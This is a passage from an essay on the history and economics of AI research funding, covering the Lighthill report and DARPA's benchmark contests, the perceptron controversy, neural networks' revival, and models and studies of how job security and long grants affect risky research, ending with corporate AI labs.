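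Britain cut AI funding most sharply. In 1973 its science funding council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in the field. He argued that AI's successes owed more to older disciplines than to AI itself, and he was especially critical of robotics. He also stressed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets longer. A program that has ten choices at each step and checks a million sequences a second takes a tenth of a second to search a five-step problem, nearly three hours for ten steps, and about 32 years for fifteen.

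After the report, British AI research survived at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. It began to recover on a large scale in 1983, when the government started the £350 million Alvey programme in computing, partly in response to Japanese plans.

The effect in the United States is disputed. DARPA set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and then moved money away from robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. One historian of the field thought Lighthill's report had sharpened the focus of American research considerably, while Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, said it "didn't affect this country". Membership figures suggest that the 1970s winter mostly hurt the big laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh found that the main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when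 Lighthill reported in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Joining a society is easy, though, so membership is a better measure of interest than of research.

The fourth withdrawal followed a boom. Japan announced a ten-year project to build computers for AI, and in 1983 DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, planned at $1 billion over ten years. It promised the army a vehicle that drove itself, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a system for managing battles. About 60 per cent of the money went to industry, mostly to established defence contractors. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI for the first years:

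| $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | 44 | 63 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| Of which DARPA | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Applied research, including Strategic Computing | 62 | 94 | 171 | 172 | 188 |
| Total | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Much private money went into expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules that specialists supplied. Companies bought special computers called LISP machines to run them. In 1987 the market for LISP machines collapsed because ordinary workstations had become nearly as good and cost far less. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. Koch and Peterson mention a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule against it. Contractors also missed milestones on the big military projects.

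DARPA's new spending on AI under the initiative ended around 1988, though the programme lasted until 1993 (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*). The table shows that federal funding was still rising in 1988, a year after the LISP machine market collapsed, but DARPA's funding for basic research was already falling, by 18 per cent in a year. The part of DARPA's budget that included basic AI research fell further, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. So in this winter customers and investors pulled back first, and the government followed.

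### The shared-task method

DARPA's managers had long struggled to tell good AI research from bad. Koch and Peterson, drawing on Roland and Shiman, report that many of them lacked the technical knowledge to assess what they funded. Grant holders followed a "code of silence" and did not embarrass each other in front of the manager, so managers watched the audience's faces during talks and noted which speakers seemed nervous. The princes in David's account had relied on experts from rival courts, who had reasons to expose each other's weak claims. But AI researchers all depended on one patron, and exposing a colleague's failure might have put everyone's funding at risk.

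In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed another way to judge speech recognition. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, ran the first competition in 1987. Researchers called the method the Common Task Framework, or more casually benchmarking. It works as follows:

1. The funder chooses a practical problem and reduces it to a task with a measurable result, such as writing down the words in a recording.
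2. It gives every team the same recordings to build a system with, and keeps other recordings hidden.
3. Each team runs its finished system on the hidden recordings, and a neutral body scores the results. For speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement agency.
4. The best score wins the grant, and every team explains how its system works.

Hiding the test matters because a program could otherwise memorise the answers. The method also prevents arguments about who won by settling the scoring in advance, which the organisers of the 1971 speech programme had failed to do. Suppose a recording contains the ten words "show me flights from Boston to Denver on Monday morning". A program that writes "Austin" for "Boston" and leaves out "on" has made two mistakes in ten words, an error rate of 20 per cent. This measure is crude because it counts both mistakes equally,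 though only the first would give the passenger flights from the wrong city.

In a 1987 competition between two teams, Carnegie Mellon entered a program based on rules about language, and the company BBN Technologies entered a statistical one, a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as a chain of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly. From many recordings, it estimates how often one sound or word follows another and what each sound usually looks like in the signal. It then picks the most probable sequence of words. If a recording fits "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" equally well, the model chooses the phrase that people use more often.

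The statistical program won narrowly, to general surprise, and won easily the following year, when five more teams took part. Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, and James Baker had used them in the speech programme at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, where they went strongly against the prevailing view. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system, recalled that linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering". The two annual contests largely settled the question after years of argument had failed to change the linguists' minds.

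The contests grew to include teams without DARPA money, from AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory, and the National Research Council found that successful techniques spread quickly to all the participants and then into products. DARPA kept funding speech research well into the late 1990s. The method probably helped, because managers could now show Congress and the armed forces an error rate that fell every year. It was not the reason large-scale funding for speech returned, since DARPA had restored that in 1984, before Sears made his proposal. Translation and other language research adopted the method later. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of how language research has changed, senior academics remembered DARPA's earlier "patient money", which required no deliverables, and a community so small that everybody knew each other. Many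 dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field had grown too large to organise itself through personal acquaintance.

A single dominant funder made the change easier. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), an analysis of what benchmark scores can prove, points out that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the method the norm. With many funders, the field would have had to agree on a common test, and researchers who disliked it could have gone to a funder with different preferences.

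### Did shared tasks narrow the field?

The National Research Council suggested in 1999 that annual evaluations might have reduced the range of approaches in speech research. Koch and Peterson criticize benchmarks much more broadly. Scientists usually value several things in a theory, including accuracy, simplicity, low cost and whether anyone can understand why it works, but a benchmark measures only accuracy. Once conferences expected a record score, the safest way to publish was to improve slightly on the method that held the record. Researchers who tried something different would probably score worse for years before they scored better, if they ever did.

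Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five approaches. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly the same each year. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. They also note that papers once commonly included charts of how accuracy improved as a program received more examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of final scores only have largely replaced these charts.

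The timing is a problem for the claim that shared tasks caused AI research to narrow. Benchmarks had dominated speech research since the late 1980s and spread through the field in the 1990s, yet decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which use quite different mathematics, all competed in that period, and each was popular for a while. The field narrowed about 25 years after the first contest, when one method began to gain far more than the others from larger datasets and faster chips. Koch and Peterson accept this, and attribute the narrowing to benchmarks combined with data, computing power and the growing role of large companies. Their figures also show that the number of papers on other methods was steady, so these methods lost share in a growing field but did not necessarily lose researchers.

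Benchmarks may even have widened the field by speeding the acceptance of neural networks. In the discussion published as *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalled a lot of stigma around neural networks before 2012. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept them without benchmarks. Benchmark scores gave unpopular methods a way to succeed that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions, as they had for hidden Markov models. They gave much less help to methods that were promising but not yet accurate, as neural networks had been for most of their history.

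### Neural networks abandoned

In the 1950s and 1960s, Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks, called perceptrons, competed for attention and money with symbolic AI, in which McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon wrote programs that manipulated symbols by rules. Rosenblatt made ambitious claims for his machines. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which dismissed most writing on the subject as without scientific value and proved limits on what a network with one trained layer could do.

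The simplest example of such a limit takes four lines of algebra. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. This requires:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so t is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ is more than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ is more than t.
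- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

The two middle conditions make w₁ + w₂ more than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and a third can output 1 when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that larger networks would be just as disappointing.

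The sociologist Mikel Olazaran concluded in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the proofs in *Perceptrons* did not by themselves settle whether research on neural networks should continue, although many accounts say the book killed it. Researchers could read the proofs as a reason to give up or as a reason to work on training several layers. The pessimistic reading won because symbolic AI was becoming established at the same time, with its own centres, authority and access to funds, and the story of a decisive refutation helped to justify its position. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, people rewrote the history again. Work's summary of Olazaran's research in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) also stresses the computing limits that neural networks had run into by the end of the 1960s.

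ARPA, the most important patron, gave its money mainly to three or four centres run by symbolic researchers, who also advised the agency on its plans. Minsky was both a leading recipient of this money and a critic of Rosenblatt's work. These histories contain no evidence that he blocked anyone's grant, but a patron that relied on a few people for advice was unlikely to hear a strong case for the approach they rejected. Rosenblatt's field lost its chief advocate when he died in a boating accident in 1971, two years after *Perceptrons* appeared.

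### Neural networks recovered

Neural networks became respectable again in the second half of the 1980s. David Rumelhart and his colleagues showed that backpropagation, which several people had already discovered, could train networks with more than one layer. By one estimate, publications on neural networks rose tenfold between 1980 and 1990. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun built a network, later known as LeNet, that recognised handwritten digits.

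Interest in neural networks fell again in the late 1990s, and government decisions had little to do with it. Training a network was slow on ordinary computers and took many attempts and considerable skill. Researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate examples into classes by the widest possible margin. These were easier to train, performed about as well on the data then available, and came with mathematical guarantees.

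In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which has both public and private funding, started a programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It brought together a small group of computer scientists, neuroscientists and others, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The institute mostly paid for members to meet regularly and gave them some research support, without building a large laboratory. It based its funding on who the researchers were and what they wanted to study, much as Licklider had done, but the sums were far smaller than ARPA's early grants.

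In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way of training networks with many layers one layer at a time. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited the group CIFAR had brought together with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. All three belonged to the group, so their account is not neutral. Simpler training methods soon made the 2006 method mostly unnecessary. The group's lasting contribution was probably to keep people working on deep networks, and to give them students and collaborators, while most reviewers were sceptical.

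In 2009, Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford published work showing that graphics processors (GPUs) could train neural networks far faster than ordinary chips. Nvidia had designed GPUs for video games, which require the same simple calculation for many points on a screen at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time.

The other change was in data. Computer vision researchers built ImageNet by paying many people small sums over the internet to label photographs with the objects in them. Its yearly contest, which began in 2010, used 1.3 million images. Like DARPA's speech contests, it had a common dataset, a hidden test and one main score.

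In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the best competitor. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from more than twenty years earlier, but AlexNet had 60 million weights and LeNet about 10,000. Within a few years, neural networks went from an unfashionable minority interest to the main subject of the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers' careers during this shift, treats 2013 as the first year of the new era.

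### Money, ideas and computers

People disagree about whether funding, ideas or hardware was the main reason for the AI winters and the field's later recovery. Their effects are hard to separate because funders withdrew money when results disappointed them, so a drop in funding could be a cause of slow progress or a consequence of it. The best evidence comes from cases where one of the three changed while the others did not.

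Expert systems are the clearest example of research limited by a weak idea rather than by a lack of money. Federal spending on AI rose 2.6-fold between 1984 and 1988, and private investors also spent heavily, but the programs remained brittle. People had to supply every rule, and nobody had a good way to make a program handle cases its rules left out. Machine translation before 1966 is similar. Rules alone did not work well enough, and computers of the time could not hold the data that later made statistical translation work.

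Cuts did the most damage where researchers had no other funder. DARPA ended its speech programme in 1976, but IBM kept funding statistical speech research. James and Janet Baker worked there before founding Dragon Systems, which later sold a leading dictation program. British robotics had no equivalent of IBM and lost about a decade, though its researchers might have achieved little in that time even with funding.

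The two great successes do not fit well with the hypothesis that AI was waiting for a new idea. Hidden Markov models were about twenty years old when they won in 1987, and the core of AlexNet was older than that in 2012. In both cases the field had the method but could not yet use it well. Koch and Peterson go too far in arguing that neural networks took over without any major intellectual advance. AlexNet also used a simpler type of unit, which its developers found made training several times faster, and a technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. These ideas were small, but without them the network would have been slower and less accurate.

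Computing speed best explains the delay. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years, computers in 1986 were about 8,000 times slower than in 2012, and the same training would have taken about 130 years. A university in 1986 would have needed thousands of times the budget to train the network in the same time, and it would not have had a million labelled photographs to train it on. More generous funding of neural networks in the 1980s could have paid for better theory and more trained researchers, but it could not have produced AlexNet.

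Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this kind of explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another, which suited symbolic programs and held back neural networks. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats and other objects, and that a year later another group did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics processors. She worries that hardware is now holding back other ideas, because companies design chips around the calculations that today's neural networks need. One example is capsule networks, a design Hinton favoured, which run poorly on those chips.

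Her argument makes it risky to treat a field's neglect of an idea as evidence against the idea, because a poor fit with hardware can hide a good one. But a good fit with hardware cannot rescue a bad idea. Symbolic AI had computers built specially for it, the LISP machines, and expert systems failed anyway. Chance also plays a smaller part once an idea has had some success, because customers then pay for hardware that suits it. Nvidia began to design chips for neural networks only after researchers had shown that gaming chips worked well. The word "lottery" therefore describes the years before 2012 better than the years since.

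Hooker does not explain who keeps working on an idea until suitable hardware arrives. For neural networks, that took more than twenty years after backpropagation became well known, and the researchers who kept working on them had some protection from changes in research fashion. Hinton and Bengio held permanent university posts. LeCun worked in a corporate laboratory that could fund research with no immediate product, and later moved to New York University. CIFAR provided modest additional funding to these researchers, who already had jobs. A researcher on a three-year contract who had to publish record scores to get the next one would have had good reason to switch to support vector machines in 1998.

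## Job security, long grants and risky research

In 1998, a researcher could choose neural networks, which might succeed later, or support vector machines, which were already producing papers. Economists call trying an uncertain method exploration and repeating a proven one exploitation. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how the terms of a job or grant affect this choice, and economists have since tested parts of the model on scientists.

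### When trying a new method pays

The model has two periods, and the work in each either succeeds or fails. Suppose an established method succeeds with probability 0.6, and the researcher initially estimates that a new method will succeed with probability 0.5. If the new method works in the first period, the researcher raises that estimate to 0.9, but if it fails, the researcher lowers the estimate to 0.1 and goes back to the established method.

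A researcher with two secure periods can expect 1.20 successes from the established method. Trying a new method first yields an expected 0.5 successes in the first period and, with equal chances, 0.9 or 0.6 in the second. The expected total is 1.25, so exploring is worthwhile despite a small early loss. Now suppose a failure in the first period ends the funding.

| | Established method throughout | New method first |
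|---|---|---|
| Two secure periods | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.25 |
| Failure ends the funding | 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95 |

The established method is now slightly better. Both choices are worth less than before, but exploring loses more value because an explorer is more likely to fail, and one who fails has no second period in which to return to the old method.

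Manso gives a general condition for the secure case. If p is the established method's chance of success and s is the new method's chance after one success, exploring pays when the new method's initial chance is at least

p − p(s − p) / (1 + s − p)

With p at 0.6 and s at 0.9, this comes to about 0.46. If a failure leads to dismissal, the figure rises to about 0.51, so the threat rules out only the new methods that fall between those two figures. For some choices of numbers, the threat makes no difference. Over three periods, exploring produces at least 1.35 expected successes against 1.18, even if any failure ends the funding, because a researcher who has found a method that works nine times in ten is less likely to lose funding than one whose method works six times in ten.

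Risky research needs time as well as security. If a new method has a 0.2 chance of working at first and a 0.9 chance in every period after a success, exploring it beats using the established method only when a secure post lasts at least eight periods. If any failure ends the funding, the post must be able to last at least fourteen.

Exploration is worth more to a laboratory than to the person who does it. If one member of a team of ten tries the new method in the original example, the team loses 0.1 successes on average in the first period. In the second period, there is a 50% chance that all ten can use a method that works 90% of the time instead of 60%. The team therefore gains 1.5 successes on average, of which the explorer's own share is 0.15.

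### How to pay someone to explore

Manso's main results concern an employer who sees whether the work succeeded, but not which method the researcher used or whether the researcher worked at all. Ordinary performance pay rewards early success, and the established method is the safest way to get it. An employer who wants exploration should therefore pay no bonus for a first success alone, reward success that lasts, and sometimes pay for an early failure. A researcher who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

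Paying for failure can make sense because failure can be evidence that a researcher tried the new method. In the example, a first-period failure is 1.25 times as likely with the new method as with the old one (0.5 against 0.4). Two successes in a row are also 1.25 times as likely (0.45 against 0.36), so the two results are equally good evidence that the researcher explored. For the long shot, failure is twice as likely with the new method, while two successes are only half as likely, so an employer who rewarded only success would be paying people to avoid the long shot. Idle people fail too, so a payment for failure works only alongside a large reward for later success.

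Manso's model supports job security less strongly than is commonly thought. The threat of dismissal pushes researchers towards safe methods, but it also discourages shirking. Security therefore helps when researchers are mainly tempted to play safe, while the threat of dismissal helps when they are mainly tempted to shirk. The employer also has to commit in advance to keeping a researcher who fails, because letting them go may be cheaper at that point, and a researcher who expects to be dismissed will not explore. A series of short contracts therefore costs the employer more than one long contract, and in some cases no series of short contracts will work.

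*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) tests the model in an experiment. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either keep to a strategy that was known to work or look for a better one. Those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later profits explored more, and were more likely to find a better strategy, than those on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. Fixed wages were the safest of the three arrangements, so security without a later reward was not enough to produce the same exploration. However, running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from running a research laboratory, and nobody's career was at stake.

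### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, though by his own account a failure would have ended his funding. Within four years he had good evidence that it could be done. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

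Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story and ask what happens when scientists don't have to take that gamble. They studied the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research charity. The programme appoints people instead of funding specified projects, typically for five years at first, and encourages them to change direction when an idea fails. Investigators who lose the appointment get two more years of money while they look for other support.

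The institute's first review is meant to be lenient, and it is in practice. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments, compared with 28 per cent at the second review. A scientist's recent papers predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first. This pattern is close to the optimal policy in Manso's model.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses exceptional scientists, so we would learn little from comparing its investigators with ordinary grant holders. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from past papers, grants and other characteristics, and gave more weight to prize winners who were more likely to be appointed. If the weight is the chance of appointment divided by the chance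 of not being appointed, a prize winner with a 50 per cent chance has a weight of one and a prize winner with a 10 per cent chance has a weight of about a ninth. They dropped four investigators with no comparable prize winner and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then compared the change in each group's output instead of its level.

The estimated effect depends a good deal on the method:

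| Extra papers by Howard Hughes investigators | Compared with prize winners, unweighted | Compared with own past, unweighted | Compared with own past, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most cited 5 per cent | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most cited 1 per cent | 162% | 44% | 97% |

The economists prefer the last column. Its best-known figure, the near doubling of top papers, has a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from an increase of roughly 23 per cent to one of 215 per cent. In every column the effect is largest for the most cited work. The two groups' output followed similar trends for about three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme after three years would have seen no benefit.

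The investigators also reused fewer of their old subject keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work. They published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of bolder projects. I find this less persuasive than the other results, because someone who publishes more papers will usually publish more weak ones. With comparable weighting, total output rose by about 25 per cent and weak papers by 31 to 37 per cent, so the share of weak papers grew only slightly.

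The research blog Nintil questions whether any weighting could make the groups comparable. Before appointment, the investigators had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the prize winners. By the end of the study period the ratio was about 2.7, so most of the gap existed before appointment. The most successful prize winner finished with 38 such papers and the most successful investigator with 144. The institute's judges may also have spotted people who were about to do something new. Azoulay and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, and in their data investigators' output was already unusually high in the years just before appointment.

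Nintil also questions the contrast with the NIH. The study describes three-year grants as typical, but fewer than a tenth of the NIH's standard grants now run for three years or less. The study's figures cover grants from 1970 to 2002, and elsewhere it gives the usual length as three to five years. The gap between the two systems was therefore smaller than its summary table implies, and it is even smaller now.

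Another difficulty is that Howard Hughes investigators had much larger budgets than NIH grant holders, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators published no more papers per dollar. Ordinary grants have a small average return, which makes it less likely that money alone doubled the number of top papers, though that average may not hold for elite scientists. The programme also combined long funding, lenient early review, freedom to change topic and detailed advice from eminent scientists, so the study can measure only the effect of the whole package.

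The advice would be hard to scale up because it takes the time of the same eminent scientists. A larger programme would also have to appoint less exceptional people. Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that supports nearly the opposite policy of starting many projects and soon stopping those that show no promise. That could work if the projects already exist. But if scientists propose ambitious projects only when they expect to have time to finish them, a funder known for stopping projects early will receive fewer such proposals.

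### Tenure

The most common form of job security in research is tenure, a permanent university post that in the United States follows a probation of about six years. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines through the tenure decision. The academics' publication rate rose steeply during probation and peaked just before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell substantially in subjects such as mathematics and sociology.

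The academics' work became more novel after tenure, as the theory of exploration predicts. But they wrote fewer highly cited papers, unlike the Howard Hughes investigators. The change came in the year of tenure even among people of the same career age who received tenure at different times, so ageing does not explain it.

Several things could explain why the two results differ. Howard Hughes investigators still faced a demanding second review, while a tenured professor can keep the post without another success. This fits the lemonade experiment, in which a fixed wage alone did poorly. Unfamiliar work may also take longer to be cited. Some of the decline in highly cited papers after tenure could be a return to normal, because universities grant tenure to people who have just had unusually good years. Tripodi and colleagues' comparisons by tenure year cannot fully remove this effect.

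Tenure protects a professor's job, including against dismissal for unpopular opinions, but Nintil points out that in the United States it usually guarantees only nine months' salary a year and doesn't cover equipment or assistants. A biologist with tenure must keep winning grants to run a laboratory, which probably explains why output in laboratory subjects stays high after tenure. A mathematician needs little more than a salary, so tenure gives them more freedom, including to publish less. Academic AI research has become less like mathematics and more like biology in this respect, as experiments have come to need more chips.

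### What grant committees renew

If a tenured scientist depends on grants, the grant committee's attitude to risk matters more than the university's. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard grants between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant produced, then compared how often the riskiest and safest tenths of grants were renewed, allowing for differences between investigators and institutions.

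| Sign of risk taking | Lower renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results were either outstanding or very poor | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Papers displaced earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Investigator moved away from earlier topics | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Topics differed from those of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

By the first measure, the renewal rate fell from about 46 to 37 per cent. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately and found that it was associated with higher renewal rates. The committees seem to like new subjects but dislike projects that may fail. The penalty for risk was larger for inexperienced investigators, who are harmed most by losing a grant.

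A funder might be right to penalise some risky projects, since many are bad. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the NIH went too far, partly because patents cited papers from renewed risky grants more often. This suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard than safe ones. The citation result is weaker evidence about projects that just missed renewal, because a few very successful grants can raise an average. The study is also observational, and committees may have seen faults in a project that aren't visible in its papers.

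The study shows what committees renewed, but not what scientists would have chosen to propose. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, which were quick awards for Covid-19 research. In it, 78 per cent said they would change their research considerably if grant agencies did not constrain them. People tend to overestimate their own boldness, but the figure is consistent with applicants avoiding risk before any committee sees their proposals.

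### Bell Labs

Bell Labs is the usual example of a company that gave researchers time. Its parent, AT&T, held a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service and could reliably fund research every year. In the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people, some 1,200 of them with doctorates. Its researchers did not have to write grant applications, and a project could run for years.

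The transistor shows how this helped. In 1945 William Shockley tried and failed to control the current in a piece of semiconductor with an electric field. The next year John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. Experiments on the surface led Bardeen and Walter Brattain to the first transistor in December 1947. In Manso's terms, the early failure supplied information, and the researchers still had their jobs when it became useful. They also had a clear practical goal, because AT&T wanted to replace the fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches in its network.

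Security had drawbacks too. AT&T spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the Picturephone, a video telephone that it launched in 1970 and that few customers wanted. Bell Labs was also rich and could hire many of the best physicists in the country, so its record can't be used to separate the effect of security from the effects of money and talent.

The end of AT&T's monopoly comes a little closer to testing how security affects research. A legal settlement broke up the company in 1984, and it split again in the mid-1990s. By then Yann LeCun's group had turned its digit-reading neural network into a system that read bank cheques. The second split sent the researchers and the product team to different companies, and LeCun spent the next several years largely on a format for compressing scanned documents. Neural networks were already going out of fashion, so he might have changed subject anyway.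 But a large, successful application did not protect the project from a reorganisation unrelated to its merits.

Evidence from companies in general favours some protection. Manso cites studies finding that firms innovate more where laws make dismissal harder, and that start-ups innovate more when their investors tolerate failure. Another study found that research managers with long-term incentives produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. But it is hard to convince people that failure will be tolerated. Bank of America once set up a team to test new services in 25 branches and gave it a target failure rate of 30 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the tests failed in the first year, because the team's leader feared that too many failures would turn the rest of the bank against the team.

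### Corporate AI laboratories

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, had similar protection for several years. It lost about £470 million in 2018 and a similar amount in 2019, when its parent also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Most of its revenue came from other parts of the same corporation. It began working on predicting protein shapes in 2016, and its first system, AlphaFold, won an international contest in 2018 but was too inaccurate for most biologists. The team redesigned the system and won again in 2020 with predictions that often matched laboratory measurements. Two of its leaders shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

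DeepMind's patient approach did not lead it to every important advance. It invested heavily in programs that learned by playing games, while OpenAI, then a smaller organisation, pushed harder on scaling up language models. In 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put much of the combined group's effort into its Gemini models.

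Meta made the sharpest change. Its research group FAIR, which LeCun had founded in 2013, published widely and created PyTorch, software that much of the field uses to build neural networks. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to build frontier models. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, left in May. In October the company cut about 600 jobs in the unit, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly hired team working on its most advanced models. Meta said that smaller teams would make decisions faster. In November LeCun announced that he would leave to start a company pursuing an alternative to language models.

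OpenAI faced a similar dispute in early 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that it was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT and that senior researchers had left as a result. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the report and said that basic research still received most of the company's computing power. Outsiders cannot check his claim because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its research compute between long-term and short-term projects.

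These changes may reflect the success of the established method rather than companies frightening researchers into safe work. In the model, if the established method succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, using it for two periods yields 1.60 successes on average, while trying the new method first yields only 1.35. Even a researcher with complete security should then stay with the established method, and the same is true whenever its chance of success is above about 63 per cent. Scaling up language models has worked well enough since 2020 that a company could sensibly cut other research without becoming less tolerant of failure.

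That argument holds for a company that cares only about the next two periods. Over ten periods, if the established method has a 0.8 chance of success in each and the new one is unchanged, exploring yields at least 8.15 expected successes, compared with 8 from the established method. So a laboratory's choice depends on how far ahead its managers look and on how many other teams would benefit from a discovery. Investors and competitors can lead managers to look less far ahead.

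Many AI researchers don't fear unemployment much, because they are well paid and could easily find another job. They more often worry about access to computing power. A researcher with a guaranteed salary but no chips is in roughly the position of a tenured biologist without a grant. A company can therefore discourage risky work without firing anyone, by giving the chips to projects that promise to improve the next model. LeCun's departure also shows that investors may fund a researcher whose employer won't. But this option mostly benefits famous researchers, and a new company needs results before its money runs out.

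In late 2025, OpenAI dropped a rule that new employees had to stay six months before receiving any of their shares, saying it wanted them to take risks without fear of losing the shares. The change removes a penalty for early failure, as Manso would recommend, although his ideal contract also delays the main reward until lasting success. Nobody outside the company has measured whether the change affected what employees chose to work on.

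### Racing along a known path

Manso's model also predicts that pressure, in the form of ordinary performance pay and the threat of dismissal, is the cheaper approach when a task needs only the steady use of established methods. The race to make human insulin in bacteria in the late 1970s was close to this case. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe its scientific risk as limited, because biologists already had the basic techniques for splicing genes, though the remaining laboratory work was difficult. The young company Genentech, competing against university teams, announced success in 1978. Racing would have been less useful in early research on treating cancer with the immune system, because scientists did not know whether the approach could attack tumours without harming healthy tissue.

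The Human Genome Project is another example. Governments began it in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years, and its methods were already good enough to make success likely. In 1998 a private company, Celera, said it would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply. The public project brought its timetable forward, and both sides announced a draft in 2000. Sequencing machines were also improving quickly, so competition was not the only reason the work sped up.

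Speed can lower quality. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who determine protein structures, a task with well-established methods and an objective measure of accuracy. Proteins that looked more important attracted more competitors, and scientists determined their structures faster but less accurately. The difference was smaller among publicly funded groups that had less reason to race for credit.

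AI companies raced in the same way to match OpenAI's o1, which had already removed the main uncertainty for them. Secure jobs and five-year grants would probably have added little to such work. But the race began only after somebody had spent time on an approach that might have failed, and its speed doesn't show how long the next such approach will take to find.

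## Expulsion and migration of researchers

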